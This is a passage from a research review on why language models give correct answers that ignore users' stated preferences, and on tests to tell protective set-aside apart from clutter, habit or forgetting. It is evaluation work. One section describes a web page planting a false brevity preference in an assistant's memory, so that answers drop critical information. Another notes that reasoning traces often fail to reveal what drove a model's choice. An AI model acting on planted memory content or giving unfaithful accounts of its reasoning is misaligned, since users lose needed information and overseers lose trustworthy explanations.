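A request about style, length or format is more likely to lead to a wrong answer when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. Across 16 pairings of model and hard benchmark, Fan found that asking for JSON tended to lower scores more for models that did worse on the other hard benchmarks, with a moderate correlation of 0.50. The relationship disappears when a task is so hard that the model is mostly wrong anyway, as Opus 4.7 was on Humanity's Last Exam.

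A request is also more likely to lead to a wrong answer when it cuts the model's reasoning short. Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answer through a software tool, with no text beforehand. The model's typical response shrank from 752 tokens to 328, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. A strict word limit could also lower the score of a model that works out its answer in the visible text.

A request is also more likely to cause a wrong answer when the model has to satisfy it while still solving the problem. Models regain most of the lost accuracy when they can solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards, although some of that gain may come from the extra step giving them more room to reason.

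Asking for a one-sentence answer carries little risk of error when the model only has to recall a number, such as the boiling point of water. The risk is greater for a drug dosage problem that requires converting units and adjusting for body weight. If the model does its working in the visible response, it has to fit the whole calculation into that sentence or guess the result.

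## Why a correct answer may not follow the preference

A model that answers correctly but ignores a preference may have done so to keep the answer correct. Okite and colleagues give this as the general reason for alignment failures. If they are right, it would explain many of the responses that ignore a preference.

Okite and colleagues base this on reading responses and comparing which preferences each model failed to follow. The only example they print is the answer about gases, which used technical terms for a user who dislikes them. Nothing in it suggests that the model considered plainer wording and rejected it as less accurate. They also didn't test whether accuracy was the reason, for example by checking whether the model would have got the question wrong if it had answered in plain language.

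The pattern of failures fits more than one explanation. Most models' alignment failures tend to involve preferences for clarity on MMLU and for creativity on TruthfulQA. Models may ignore these preferences to protect accuracy, since a physics explanation without technical terms may lose an important condition, and a creative answer about a myth may end up repeating it. But plain explanations of physics are also hard to write, and models may have learned to answer exam questions in technical language. Okite and colleagues add that the distribution of failures varies across models, so one reason is unlikely to account for all of them.

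### Rival explanations

At least five other explanations could produce a correct answer that doesn't follow the preference. Each predicts failures in different places.

| Explanation | What happens | Where failures should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | The model leaves the preference unfollowed because following it would endanger the answer | Where following the preference would make the answer wrong |
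| Overlooked | The preference has too little influence among the other text in the prompt | Long or cluttered prompts |
| Judged irrelevant | The model treats the preference as not applying to the question | Preferences that suit the question poorly |
| Beyond its ability | The model tries to follow the preference and fails | Weaker models and demanding preferences, even on easy questions |
| Forgotten | The preference loses influence while the model reasons | Long reasoning, with the preference stated only at the start |
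| Habit | Training has made another style so likely that one request doesn't change it | Preferences far from the model's usual style |

These predictions overlap because a hard question may need long reasoning and technical language, and may also be risky to simplify. A high failure rate on hard questions therefore fits several rows.

Correct answers alone are not evidence of protection. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and independently misses 10% of preferences by accident, 9% of its responses will be correct but not follow the preference.

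Recent work on personalization suggests that models usually apply a preference even when it is irrelevant. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation where a preference should guide the answer with one where it shouldn't. In their written responses, eight models used the preference in both situations for 71% to 92% of pairs. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had to choose from the options at a market counter. The model told the user to skip the counter's coffee urn and buy coffee at another shop later. *BenchPreS* (2026) found similar behaviour in formal messages, including emojis in financial advice and a legal dispute laid out as a school newsletter.

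Models also don't reliably protect content from a preference that endangers it. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a web page planted a false preference for short answers in the assistant's memory, and the median length of Gemini's answers fell from 482 words to 4. The short answers left out critical information, and a model that put content first would have kept more of it. These studies mostly concern advice and messages rather than factual questions, so they don't rule out that models protect content in PERG, but they make that a poor default assumption.

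### Adding irrelevant preferences

PERG includes a condition that helps distinguish a model that sets a preference aside to protect its answer from one that overlooks the preference. Okite and colleagues inserted a relevant preference in third place among the five irrelevant ones, such as the one for vegan skincare. The model had to find the one preference out of six that applied to the question.

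The next table compares this mixed list with the relevant preference alone. The set-aside rates are calculated as before. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly at baseline.

| Model | Alignment failure, alone → mixed | Breakage, alone → mixed | Set aside, alone → mixed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 4.4 → 15.9 | 5.6 → 6.9 | 3.4 → 14.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.6 → 13.7 | 16.8 → 18.8 | 4.1 → 8.5 |
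| Mixtral-8x7B | 12.9 → 35.2 | 17.3 → 17.8 | 8.8 → 27.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.4 → 34.1 | 26.3 → 21.1 | 7.5 → 24.4 |
| Janus-7B | 19.5 → 78.2 | 21.9 → 43.9 | 12.7 → 39.1 |

Llama3-70B ignored the preference about four times as often with the mixed list. This probably wasn't to protect the answer's correctness, because a remark about skincare doesn't make a brief answer any riskier. The irrelevant preferences are a more likely cause. They may have weakened the effect of the relevant one, or the model may have ignored the whole list because most of it didn't apply.

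The results by question source also count against the idea that the model ignores preferences to protect correct answers. Llama3-70B's alignment failure rose by 21 points on TruthfulQA, from 1.5% to 22.5%, but by only 7.5 points on MMLU. Yet the model lost the fewest correct answers to a relevant preference on TruthfulQA, so it had the least to protect there.

With the mixed list, Mistral-7B followed the preference much less often and also made fewer errors. Its breakage rate was 21.1%, almost the same as the 20.6% with the five irrelevant preferences alone. A simple explanation is that the relevant preference had been causing errors, and burying it in the list weakened its influence on both style and answer. The model need not have begun to put correctness first, though an evaluator who saw only that it followed the preference less and made fewer errors might conclude that it had.

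The overall figures include the CommonsenseQA results, which probably have the scoring fault described earlier. But the same pattern appears on MMLU alone, where Mistral-7B's alignment failure rose from 13.2% to 32.1% and its breakage fell from 27.3% to 22.5%.

Responses that did not follow the preference were still wrong more often than those that did. With the mixed list, Llama3-70B was wrong in about 12% of the responses that did not follow the preference and 6% of those that did. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 28% and 17%, and the other three models had a gap in the same direction.

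Okite and colleagues don't specify whether the judge received only the relevant preference or all six. A judge that received all six might have given lower scores to responses that sensibly ignored the skincare preference, which would exaggerate the effect of adding irrelevant preferences.

Coding tests support the clutter explanation. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 programming problems with one to six style rules, such as including a licence notice or keeping lines short. The rules were chosen not to conflict, and automated checks, rather than an LLM judge, assessed both the rules and the code. As the number of rules grew, models followed all of them less often, but the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable. Correct programs that broke a rule therefore became more common, even though adding something like a licence notice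 is very unlikely to break working code.

Part of that decline comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that follows each of six rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all six only 74% of the time. This can't explain the PERG result, where the model had to follow only one preference.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) examined whether failures on different constraints go together, using 36 constraints and 15 models. Only one pair of constraints showed a negative correlation, and it was tiny (−0.055). Negative correlations should be common if models give up one constraint to satisfy another, so the failures look more like separate errors than trade-offs. However, the constraints didn't include getting a factual answer right.

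### Does reasoning make models follow instructions less well?

A model that reasons before it answers has more chance to notice that the preference conflicts with the correct answer. If models often set the preference aside to protect the correct answer, reasoning should lead to more responses that set it aside and fewer errors.

Qwen3-32B fits this prediction in PERG, since turning on its thinking mode reduced breakage but led to more responses that ignored the preference. On CommonsenseQA, however, thinking cut breakage from 17.1% to 9.4% without causing the model to ignore more preferences, as alignment failure stayed at about 3%. Qwen3-8B showed no trade-off between breakage and ignored preferences overall.

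Results from prompting models to think step by step give weaker support. Alignment failure rose in four of the five models that Okite and colleagues tested this way, but only Mistral-7B also had fewer breakage errors. Llama3-8B ignored more preferences without becoming more accurate. Its alignment failure rose from 7.6% to 13.1%, while its breakage rate barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.1%.

Reasoning can also reduce instruction-following when a task has no factual answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without a prompt to reason step by step on IFEval, which includes requests for letters, advertisements and poems. Thirteen of 14 models followed fewer instructions with the prompt. Llama3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The prompt also lowered every model's score on ComplexBench, a set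 of 1,150 more complicated instructions.

The researchers then read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements. It hurt when a model focused on content and overlooked a simple rule, or when it added a seemingly helpful explanation or translation that broke one. These errors came from misplaced focus and habit, not from trying to keep an answer true.

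Some of the measured drop may come from how responses are scored. In one published example, the user wants an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku obeys every rule, but Li and colleagues count the response as a violation because the reasoning before the haiku contains commas.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this problem by removing the reasoning before scoring. It tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with built-in thinking on and off, keeping the model and the user's prompt the same. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

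Thinking raised Qwen3's pass rates by 5.3 points on five kinds of instruction that require planning, such as reaching a word count. It lowered them by 8.5 points on nine kinds that require exact form, such as using no commas or only lowercase letters. Senthil Kumar made these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between them was inevitable. Applying the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent was a better test. Thinking raised all four models' pass rates on planning by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered them on exact form by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Unlike Qwen3, none of the four did worse overall with thinking.

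Length accounts for much of the loss on exact form, because a longer answer has more places where a stray comma can appear. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

Thinking could help a model follow some user preferences but make it worse at following others. For example, it might help the model stay under 100 words but make it more likely to add a sentence after a required closing phrase. A single score for instruction-following would not show this difference.

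### Whether models forget the preference

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, offer the most direct evidence for forgetting. They added instructions about length, wording or format to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of prompts. Models followed instructions less often on harder problems and when they reasoned longer.

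Difficulty could explain that pattern, so the researchers also lengthened the reasoning themselves. Each time a small DeepSeek model was about to end its reasoning, they added "Wait" to make it continue. The model followed fewer instructions as the number of additions rose from two to eight. They then added "Wait" and repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning. With this change, Qwen3-32B followed all the instructions on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, or about 65 more prompts.

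The result of the reminder supports the idea that instructions lose influence during long reasoning. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, a net loss of about 26 correct answers. The protection explanation would predict such a loss if following the instructions made correct answers less likely. The interruption itself may also have disrupted the reasoning, and Fu and colleagues report no comparison with "Wait" alone. The result therefore fits both explanations.

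Other findings don't fit the idea that models simply forget the instruction. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how long a model reasons and how well it follows instructions. Senthil Kumar found that the reasoning often mentioned the rule that the final answer then broke. Among planning instructions, the reasoning was most closely related to the rule in the 39 cases where turning on thinking caused a failure.

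Some failures may begin before the model starts to reason. Senthil Kumar recorded the internal values that Qwen3 models computed while reading the prompt with thinking off, then copied some of them into the run with thinking on that had broken the rule. For exact-form rules, at least one such change restored compliance in 52% of 156 cases. The changes affected only how the model read the prompt, so losing the rule during reasoning can't fully explain those failures. However, the study tried every layer of the model, which gave each case many chances to succeed.

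In two small models, Li and colleagues found that reasoning reduced attention to the instructions, especially when the model went on to break them. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong answers came with more attention to the constraints. Both results are only correlations, but too little attention might lead a model to ignore a preference, and too much might lead it to a wrong answer.

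### Limits of ability and habits from training

Small models may fail to follow a preference because they lack the ability. With thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B followed every instruction in 62.5% of IFEval prompts, compared with 76.5% for Qwen3-14B. IFEval doesn't require models to solve a mathematics problem at the same time, so the smaller model's extra failures don't depend on having to work out a difficult answer.

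For larger models, training may matter more. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of prompts on which it followed all the instructions fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. The training examples reinforced correct mathematics but did little to reinforce following requests about presentation. Such training could make answers that are correct but don't follow the preference more common, even if the model never weighs correctness against the preference.

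*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly a model's habits can override instructions. Six open reasoning models answered 300 questions with instructions about either the reasoning or the main response. In one example, the user asks for the sum 10 + 5 with fewer than five words of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answers 15, but its reasoning exceeds the limit. On average, the models followed instructions in 57.3% of main responses but only 15.6% of reasoning traces.

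None of the six models wrote its reasoning in JSON or all capitals when asked. GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its main responses, so it could produce the format. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded correct answers with little regard for the form of the reasoning. When they trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 238 reasoning examples that followed instructions, its use of capitals rose from zero to 35%. Most user preferences concern the main response, where habits from training may be weaker, but the same process could explain why a model keeps giving long answers to someone who wants short ones.

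### Whether accuracy and preference-following trade off

Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice correctness to follow instructions, or the reverse. In the four models they examined closely, responses that achieved both goals were less common than those that achieved only one. However, this can happen without any trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B answered 32% of problems correctly and followed all the instructions on 28%. If the two were unrelated, about 9% of responses would achieve both, 23% would only be correct and 19% would only follow the instructions. For unrelated goals, achieving both is less common than achieving only one or only the other whenever a model succeeds at each less than half the time.

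There is stronger evidence that accuracy falls when users add instructions, but it doesn't show that models ignore instructions to avoid wrong answers. Qi and colleagues' inspection of failed mathematics responses comes closer to showing this. Models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reasoned at length more often found the solution but broke a requirement about the output. The models that reasoned at length could have ignored the requirement to keep their answers correct, or they could simply be good at mathematics and poor at following format requirements.

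In ReasonIF, models followed instructions about their reasoning more often on the sources of questions they answered more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation stayed positive for all six models after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for reasoning length, although it was only 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. Each correlation was calculated from only five sources, so the exact values are not very informative. Difficulty probably affects both accuracy and instruction-following, since a hard problem can make a model miss the instruction and the answer.

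Kwon and colleagues also gave models a second attempt when their reasoning had broken the instruction. All six models then followed instructions more often and answered more accurately, even though the feedback didn't mention whether the answer was right. The extra attempt may itself have improved accuracy. But if the models had first ignored the instructions in order to keep their answers accurate, following the instructions should have tended to make the answers less accurate.

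Training on the 238 examples, by contrast, raised GPT-OSS-20B's instruction-following from 11% to 27% but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. Further training raised instruction-following to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training questions that differed from the test questions. Whether the two goals conflict therefore depends partly on how researchers try to improve one of them.

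### One outcome, several causes

"Correct but unfollowed" describes an outcome, which can have several causes at once. For example, a model may tend to give long answers, and a cluttered prompt may then weaken the one request that would have shortened this one. Not following the preference may also have kept the answer correct, but showing this requires testing whether following it would have made the answer wrong.

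The set-aside rate can't substitute for that test because it doesn't measure concern for the truth. Remarks about skincare and team-building quadrupled the rate for Llama3-70B, and there is no reason to think they made the model more careful.

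## How to test whether a model set a preference aside to protect its answer

Calling a set-aside response protective involves two claims: that following the preference would probably have made the answer wrong (*protection in effect*), and that the model set the preference aside because of that risk (*protection by decision*). Either can be true without the other. Someone who oversleeps and misses a plane that later crashes is protected in effect but not by decision. The reverse is also possible, since a model might give a long answer out of caution when a short one would have been just as accurate.

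Behavioural tests can show protection in effect, because an evaluator can make the model follow the preference and count the wrong answers. To show protection by decision, the evaluator also needs evidence of how the model came to ignore the preference. The five tests for these two claims are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model repeat the preference? | The preference was available to it | The model lost or overlooked it |
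| Does it follow the same preference on easy questions? | It can comply when little is at stake | It lacks the ability, or habit is too strong |
| Asked only whether the preference should apply, does it say so? | A decision to ignore it is less likely | A decision is possible, for whatever reason |
| Does accuracy fall when the model has to comply? | Protection in effect | There was little to protect |
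| Does it ignore the preference more often when complying costs more accuracy? | Evidence of protection by decision | Habit or clutter is more likely |

### Recall and ability

*BenchPreS* includes a recall test, in which the researchers gave ten models the same stored information as in the main test, about 152 facts and preferences per user, and asked them to list the preferences. All ten had 100% recall, even though one of them, Mistral 7B, had applied only half of the preferences that suited its tasks. Losing the preference from memory is therefore unlikely to explain such failures. But the recall question directs the model to the preference and a question about gases does not, so a model can repeat a preference perfectly when asked and still barely use it in an answer.

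The easy questions should cover the same subject as the question where the model ignored the preference, because a model that avoids technical terms when discussing cooking may still use them whenever it discusses physics. Following the preference on easy questions doesn't fully rule out a lack of ability, since writing plainly while solving a hard problem is harder than writing plainly alone.

### Asking only whether the preference should apply

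In the third test, the model sees the question and the preference but only has to say whether the preference should apply. But it may judge differently when it also has to write the answer. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) studied this difference in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, but for the opposite error, in which a model applies a preference it should have set aside, such as a taste for jokes in a letter to a tax office.

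They separated three places where the error could arise. The model might not know whether the preference applies, it might know but decide wrongly, or it might decide correctly but write something inconsistent with that decision. Their data covered 3,557 preferences from BenchPreS and another benchmark, RPEval, each with a correct label of "Apply" or "Suppress". The four main models were open and had 8 to 31 billion parameters.

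The models did well when they only had to give labels. Gemma-4-31B, for example, correctly labelled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should suppress. But when it wrote responses, an LLM judge scored them 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those preferences.

Jang and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to test whether models still held information about which preferences applied. They trained the probes while the model was labelling preferences and tested them while it was preparing to write a response. In the middle-to-late layers, the probes scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.5 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The models therefore still held this information. However, a probe's confidence didn't reliably predict whether the model then behaved correctly,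 so a model can hold the information without using it.

To observe the decision, the researchers asked for the labels and the response together. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, responses followed a wrong label more often than they contradicted a right one. The labels often got worse, too. Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled 84% of the BenchPreS preferences that should be suppressed when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write a response. Models with built-in reasoning showed the same pattern. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more room to reason left its leakage score on BenchPreS at about 8.

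Ministral might have become worse at telling the two kinds of preference apart, or more inclined to say "Apply" to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these possibilities. For each preference, Jang and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two labels:

*s* = log *p*(Apply) − log *p*(Suppress)

A positive score means the model favours "Apply". The bias measure averages the change in mean score for preferences that should apply and the change for those that should not. The sensitivity measure is the chance that a randomly chosen preference that should apply scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. If all the scores rise equally, bias increases but sensitivity stays the same.

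The researchers compared three closely matched prompts, which asked for labels alone, labels followed by a fixed phrase, or labels followed by a personalized answer. They recorded the scores before the model wrote anything after the labels, so only the instruction could affect them. Compared with asking for labels alone, also asking for a personalized answer raised the scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.2. Also asking for the fixed phrase changed them by between −1.1 and +0.2.

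Ministral-3-8B's scores on BenchPreS rose by 3.0. If "Apply" and "Suppress" are the only options, a preference with a score of −2 has a 12% chance of being labeled "Apply". Adding 3.0 to the score raises the chance to about 73%.

The change in sensitivity was within the researchers' margin of error in 11 of the 12 combinations. Sensitivity fell in nine, and some margins were wide, so a small loss is possible. But Ministral's sensitivity on BenchPreS fell by only about 0.05, which is too little to explain such a large change in its labels.

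Jang and colleagues then estimated the average shift on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from each score before the model chose its label. Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct suppression on BenchPreS rose from 15% to 71%, and its responses improved too. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because the researchers changed the decision and the response changed with it. The benefit varied, however, and for Gemma on RPEval's explicitly stated preferences, the correction made no difference to the labels or the responses.

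### What carries over to ignored preferences

Evaluators can use the same procedure on responses that set a preference aside. If the model labels a preference "Apply" and then ignores it, the failure probably happened while it was writing the answer, which is evidence against a deliberate choice to protect the answer. If the model labels the preference "Suppress" and doesn't follow it, it may have decided to ignore it. The label doesn't include the reason, so the evaluator also has to check whether following the preference would make the answer less accurate.

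In Jang and colleagues' tests, having to answer made models more likely to apply preferences. If the same happens here, labels given in isolation would overstate how often models deliberately set preferences aside. But the bias may run in a different direction here, because their labels reflected whether a preference suited the situation, and accuracy was not at stake. Prompt wording also matters. In an earlier, less closely matched comparison, Gemma correctly labelled 88% of the BenchPreS preferences that should apply when it only gave labels, but 64% when it also had to answer.

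Asking for a decision can also change the behaviour the evaluator wants to explain. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested prompts that encourage a model to check for an unstated constraint. These prompts raised the share of responses mentioning the constraint from 30–50% to 84–96%, whether or not the constraint applied, and this made some answers wrong. An evaluator should therefore check whether adding the label question changes how often the model ignores preferences.

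### Making the model comply

The forced-compliance test measures how following an ignored preference would have affected the answer. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times freely and 20 times while required to follow the preference. If it is right 19 times when free and 8 times when required to comply, following the preference makes a wrong answer more likely. If it is still right 18 times when required to comply, ignoring the preference did little to protect the answer.

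The result depends on how the evaluator forces compliance. A firmer instruction, such as "Use one sentence; anything longer will be discarded", lets the model choose how to comply. Software that cuts the response off after one sentence may remove the answer. An evaluator could also sample many responses and keep only those that comply, but these may come from the occasions when complying was easiest, which would understate the risk to the answer. Asking the model to shorten a finished answer tests whether the correct answer fits in one sentence, but not whether the model could have worked it out within that limit.

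The test also needs a control group of questions on which the model followed the preference. Suppose forced compliance lowers accuracy by 25 points on the questions where the model ignored the preference. If it also lowers accuracy by 25 points in the control group, following the preference is equally risky in both groups, and the model isn't selectively ignoring it where the risk is greater. If accuracy drops by only 5 points in the control group, the model tends to ignore the preference where following it is riskier.

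The evaluator should draw both groups from questions the model answered correctly in the baseline run and sort them only by whether the response followed the preference. If the control group included only correct responses, it would be limited to questions on which the model had already followed the preference and still answered correctly. The evaluator also needs fresh samples and a placebo prompt, as in tests for breakage errors.

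### A tool that GPT-4o-mini rarely used

Fan's study of output formats contains a natural example of a model protecting its answers in effect, although it did so by not using an optional tool rather than by setting aside a user's preference. Requiring GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers through a tool cut its score on hard mathematics from 60% to 10%. When Fan made the tool optional, the model used it on only eight of 100 problems and scored 57%.

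The model got at least 49 problems right without the tool, even if all eight answers it submitted with the tool were correct. At most 10 of those 49 stayed right when the model had to use the tool, so at least 39 became wrong. Some might have changed in any second run, but ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain a fall from 57% to 10%, so avoiding the tool protected many answers.

This result doesn't show why the model avoided the tool. GPT-4o-mini may rarely use tools for mathematics, or may have had no reason to use an optional one. Offering the tool on easy problems would help separate these explanations from caution. If the model also ignored the tool on those problems, where using it would reduce accuracy only slightly, habit would be the more likely reason.

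Using the tool need not lower accuracy. When the tool was optional, GPT-4o both wrote text and called the tool in 70 of its 100 responses, and it scored 57% overall, about the same as with ordinary reasoning. If a forced-compliance test had allowed GPT-4o-mini to reason before using the tool, complying might have reduced its accuracy much less.

### Changing the cost of compliance

If a model ignores a preference because of the risk to its answer, it should do so more often when the risk is greater. Evaluators can vary the risk by varying the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o-mini, for example, lost 28 points with JSON on Fan's hard problems but 4 points on school mathematics. But hard problems can also make a model overlook a request.

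Testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second model can help, because it lost no more than two points with JSON on either set. If both models ignored the JSON request more often on hard problems, difficulty itself would be a likely cause. If only GPT-4o-mini did, the risk to accuracy would be a better explanation, although a weaker model might also be more easily overloaded.

A cleaner test keeps the question the same but removes the risk that following the preference will make the answer wrong. For example, an evaluator could let the model work out a drug dose in a private scratch space before giving the user the one-sentence answer they asked for. If the model ignored the request without a scratch space but followed it with one, that would be evidence that it had chosen to set the preference aside to protect its answer. However, the scratch space might also give the model another chance to notice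 the request. To measure that effect, the evaluator could repeat the test with a preference that doesn't threaten the answer's accuracy, such as a friendly tone.

### What reasoning traces can show

BenchPreS includes a reasoning trace from a model drafting a letter to the US immigration service. The model lists the user's preferences for sarcasm and a newsletter format, calls them inappropriate for a legal document and excludes them. In a similar trace for a factual question, the model might write that a one-sentence answer would mislead the user.

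Such a trace is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish why the model set the preference aside. The researchers chose their example from cases in which the model had successfully suppressed a preference, so it doesn't show how often models write similar reasoning and then use the preference anyway. *PairPref* distinguishes between reasoning about whether to apply a preference and reasoning about how to satisfy it. Only the first kind supports the claim that the model decided to set the preference aside to protect its answer.

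A preference may have affected the answer even if the trace doesn't mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. A model needs little reasoning to ignore a request for brevity, so its trace may not reliably show why it did so.

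An evaluator can test a stated reason by changing it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that a reasoning step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. *Position* (2026) describes changing the prompt instead, based on the factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning. Suppose a model writes four paragraphs about boiling water because, according to its trace, a bare "100 °C" would mislead someone who lives on a mountain. The evaluator can add to the prompt that the user lives by the sea. If the model still writes four paragraphs, the stated reason probably wasn't the main one.

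Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A complete investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2, so an evaluator could afford to investigate a sample of set-aside responses this way.

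### Asking the model why

An evaluator can also ask the model why it ignored a preference, but a plausible reply may only be a guess from the visible conversation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model shouldn't be able to pass a test of self-knowledge using clues in the input. They re-examined earlier experiments in which models seemed to report on their internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

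Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with training. They trained models to predict whether changing the prompt would change the models' own behaviour, and the predictions improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of themselves.

How the question is worded also matters. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five common ingredients in recipes. After training, it avoided all five for about 90% of dishes. When asked to list ingredients that it would avoid but a traditional chef would use, it named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. Yet when asked which ingredients it would personally use, it predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a method based only on how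 often it avoided each ingredient. The study tested one small model, but it shows that training can change what a model does without enabling it to describe the change on request.

Asking for a prediction is more useful than asking for a reason. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict how a response would change if a cue were removed. To test for an ignored preference, the evaluator could ask, "Would you have used one sentence if the question had been easier?" and then run the easier question to check. More elaborate prompting doesn't always help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that asking for a rationale first could make explanations seem more convincing while making them less faithful.

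Internal signals can't yet replace tests of a model's behaviour. *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) found a signal in small, older models that predicted, before writing began, whether a model would follow an instruction. The signal didn't carry over to new types of instruction, and was more closely related to the prompt's wording than to the task's difficulty. Predicting that a model will ignore a preference also doesn't explain why. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that interpret a model's internal values, and none helped another AI model predict which changes to a prompt would alter behaviour.

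### Sorting 100 set-aside responses

In this invented example, an evaluator runs the tests on 100 correct responses that ignored a request for a one-sentence answer.

| Result | Responses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't repeat the request | 5 | It lost or overlooked the request |
| It can repeat the request but doesn't follow it on easy questions | 15 | Lack of ability, or habit |
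| Compliance is safe, and the model says the request applies | 44 | Habit or clutter |
| Compliance is safe, but the model says the request doesn't apply | 12 | It judged the request irrelevant, or was needlessly cautious |
| Compliance is risky, but the model says the request applies | 15 | Protection in effect, with no sign of a decision |
| Compliance is risky, the model says the request doesn't apply, and it still ignores the request when a scratch space removes the risk | 5 | Protection in effect, for an unknown reason |
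| Compliance is risky, the model says the request doesn't apply, and it follows the request when a scratch space removes the risk | 4 | Protective set-aside |

In 24 of the 80 responses that passed the first two tests, ignoring the request had the effect of protecting the answer. Suppose forced compliance was risky on 10% of questions in a control group where the model followed the request. If the model ignored requests without regard to risk, about 8 of the 80 responses would then be to risky questions. The actual count is 24, so the model ignores the request more often on risky questions, but this doesn't establish why it did so in any particular response.

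Only four responses have good evidence for both claims. The evaluator should rerun the prompts for those four several times with and without the scratch space, because a model that only sometimes follows a request could produce the same pattern by chance.

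## When a model should set a preference aside

Whether a model should have followed a preference depends on a rule about when models should follow preferences, and the evaluator has to state that rule. Knowing why the model didn't follow the preference isn't enough to decide. Under PERG's strict rule, a correct answer that doesn't follow a relevant preference is a failure. Okite and colleagues can defend this rule because they chose preferences that should not affect the final answer, so a model should never have to choose between following the preference and answering correctly.

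A preference can stop a model from finding the correct answer even when it doesn't change what that answer is. Suppose a medicine's dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. A user asks how much an 18 kg child needs and adds, "Just the number, please." The answer is 11.25 ml however the model presents it. But reaching it takes several steps (18 × 15 = 270 mg, then 270 ÷ 120 × 5), and a model that can reason only in its visible response has nowhere to write them if it follows the preference. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy on hard mathematics when Fan asked for the answer alone. Okite and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that preferences for conciseness can cut off reasoning that a complex question needs.

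A model in this position can guess a number or write out the working. PERG's robustness error counts a wrong guess and a correct answer with unwanted working as one failure each, although a parent would much rather have the correct answer.

### Four cases

A model can often follow a user's preference without making its answer less accurate. If a user who prefers short answers asks for the boiling point of water, the model can give it correctly in one sentence, so a four-paragraph answer fails to do what the user asked.

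In the dosage example, a model with a private place to reason can avoid the conflict by working out the dose there and then replying "11.25 ml", so PERG's strict rule suits it well. A model that has to reason in the visible text can reasonably depart from the preference and show its working, so the same response can be a failure for one model and acceptable for another.

Sometimes any answer that follows the preference would mislead. Suppose a user asks, "Is paracetamol safe? Yes or no." A bare "yes" could encourage an overdose, and "no" is wrong for most people at ordinary doses. Private reasoning doesn't help, because the final answer would still mislead. Before putting a question in this group, an evaluator should look for a short, true answer, such as "None" for Phare's question about elite units.

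A preference may not suit the situation. A user who enjoys jokes in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk asking for more time to file a document. Jokes could defeat the letter's purpose even if everything in it is true.

### Preferences that do not suit the situation

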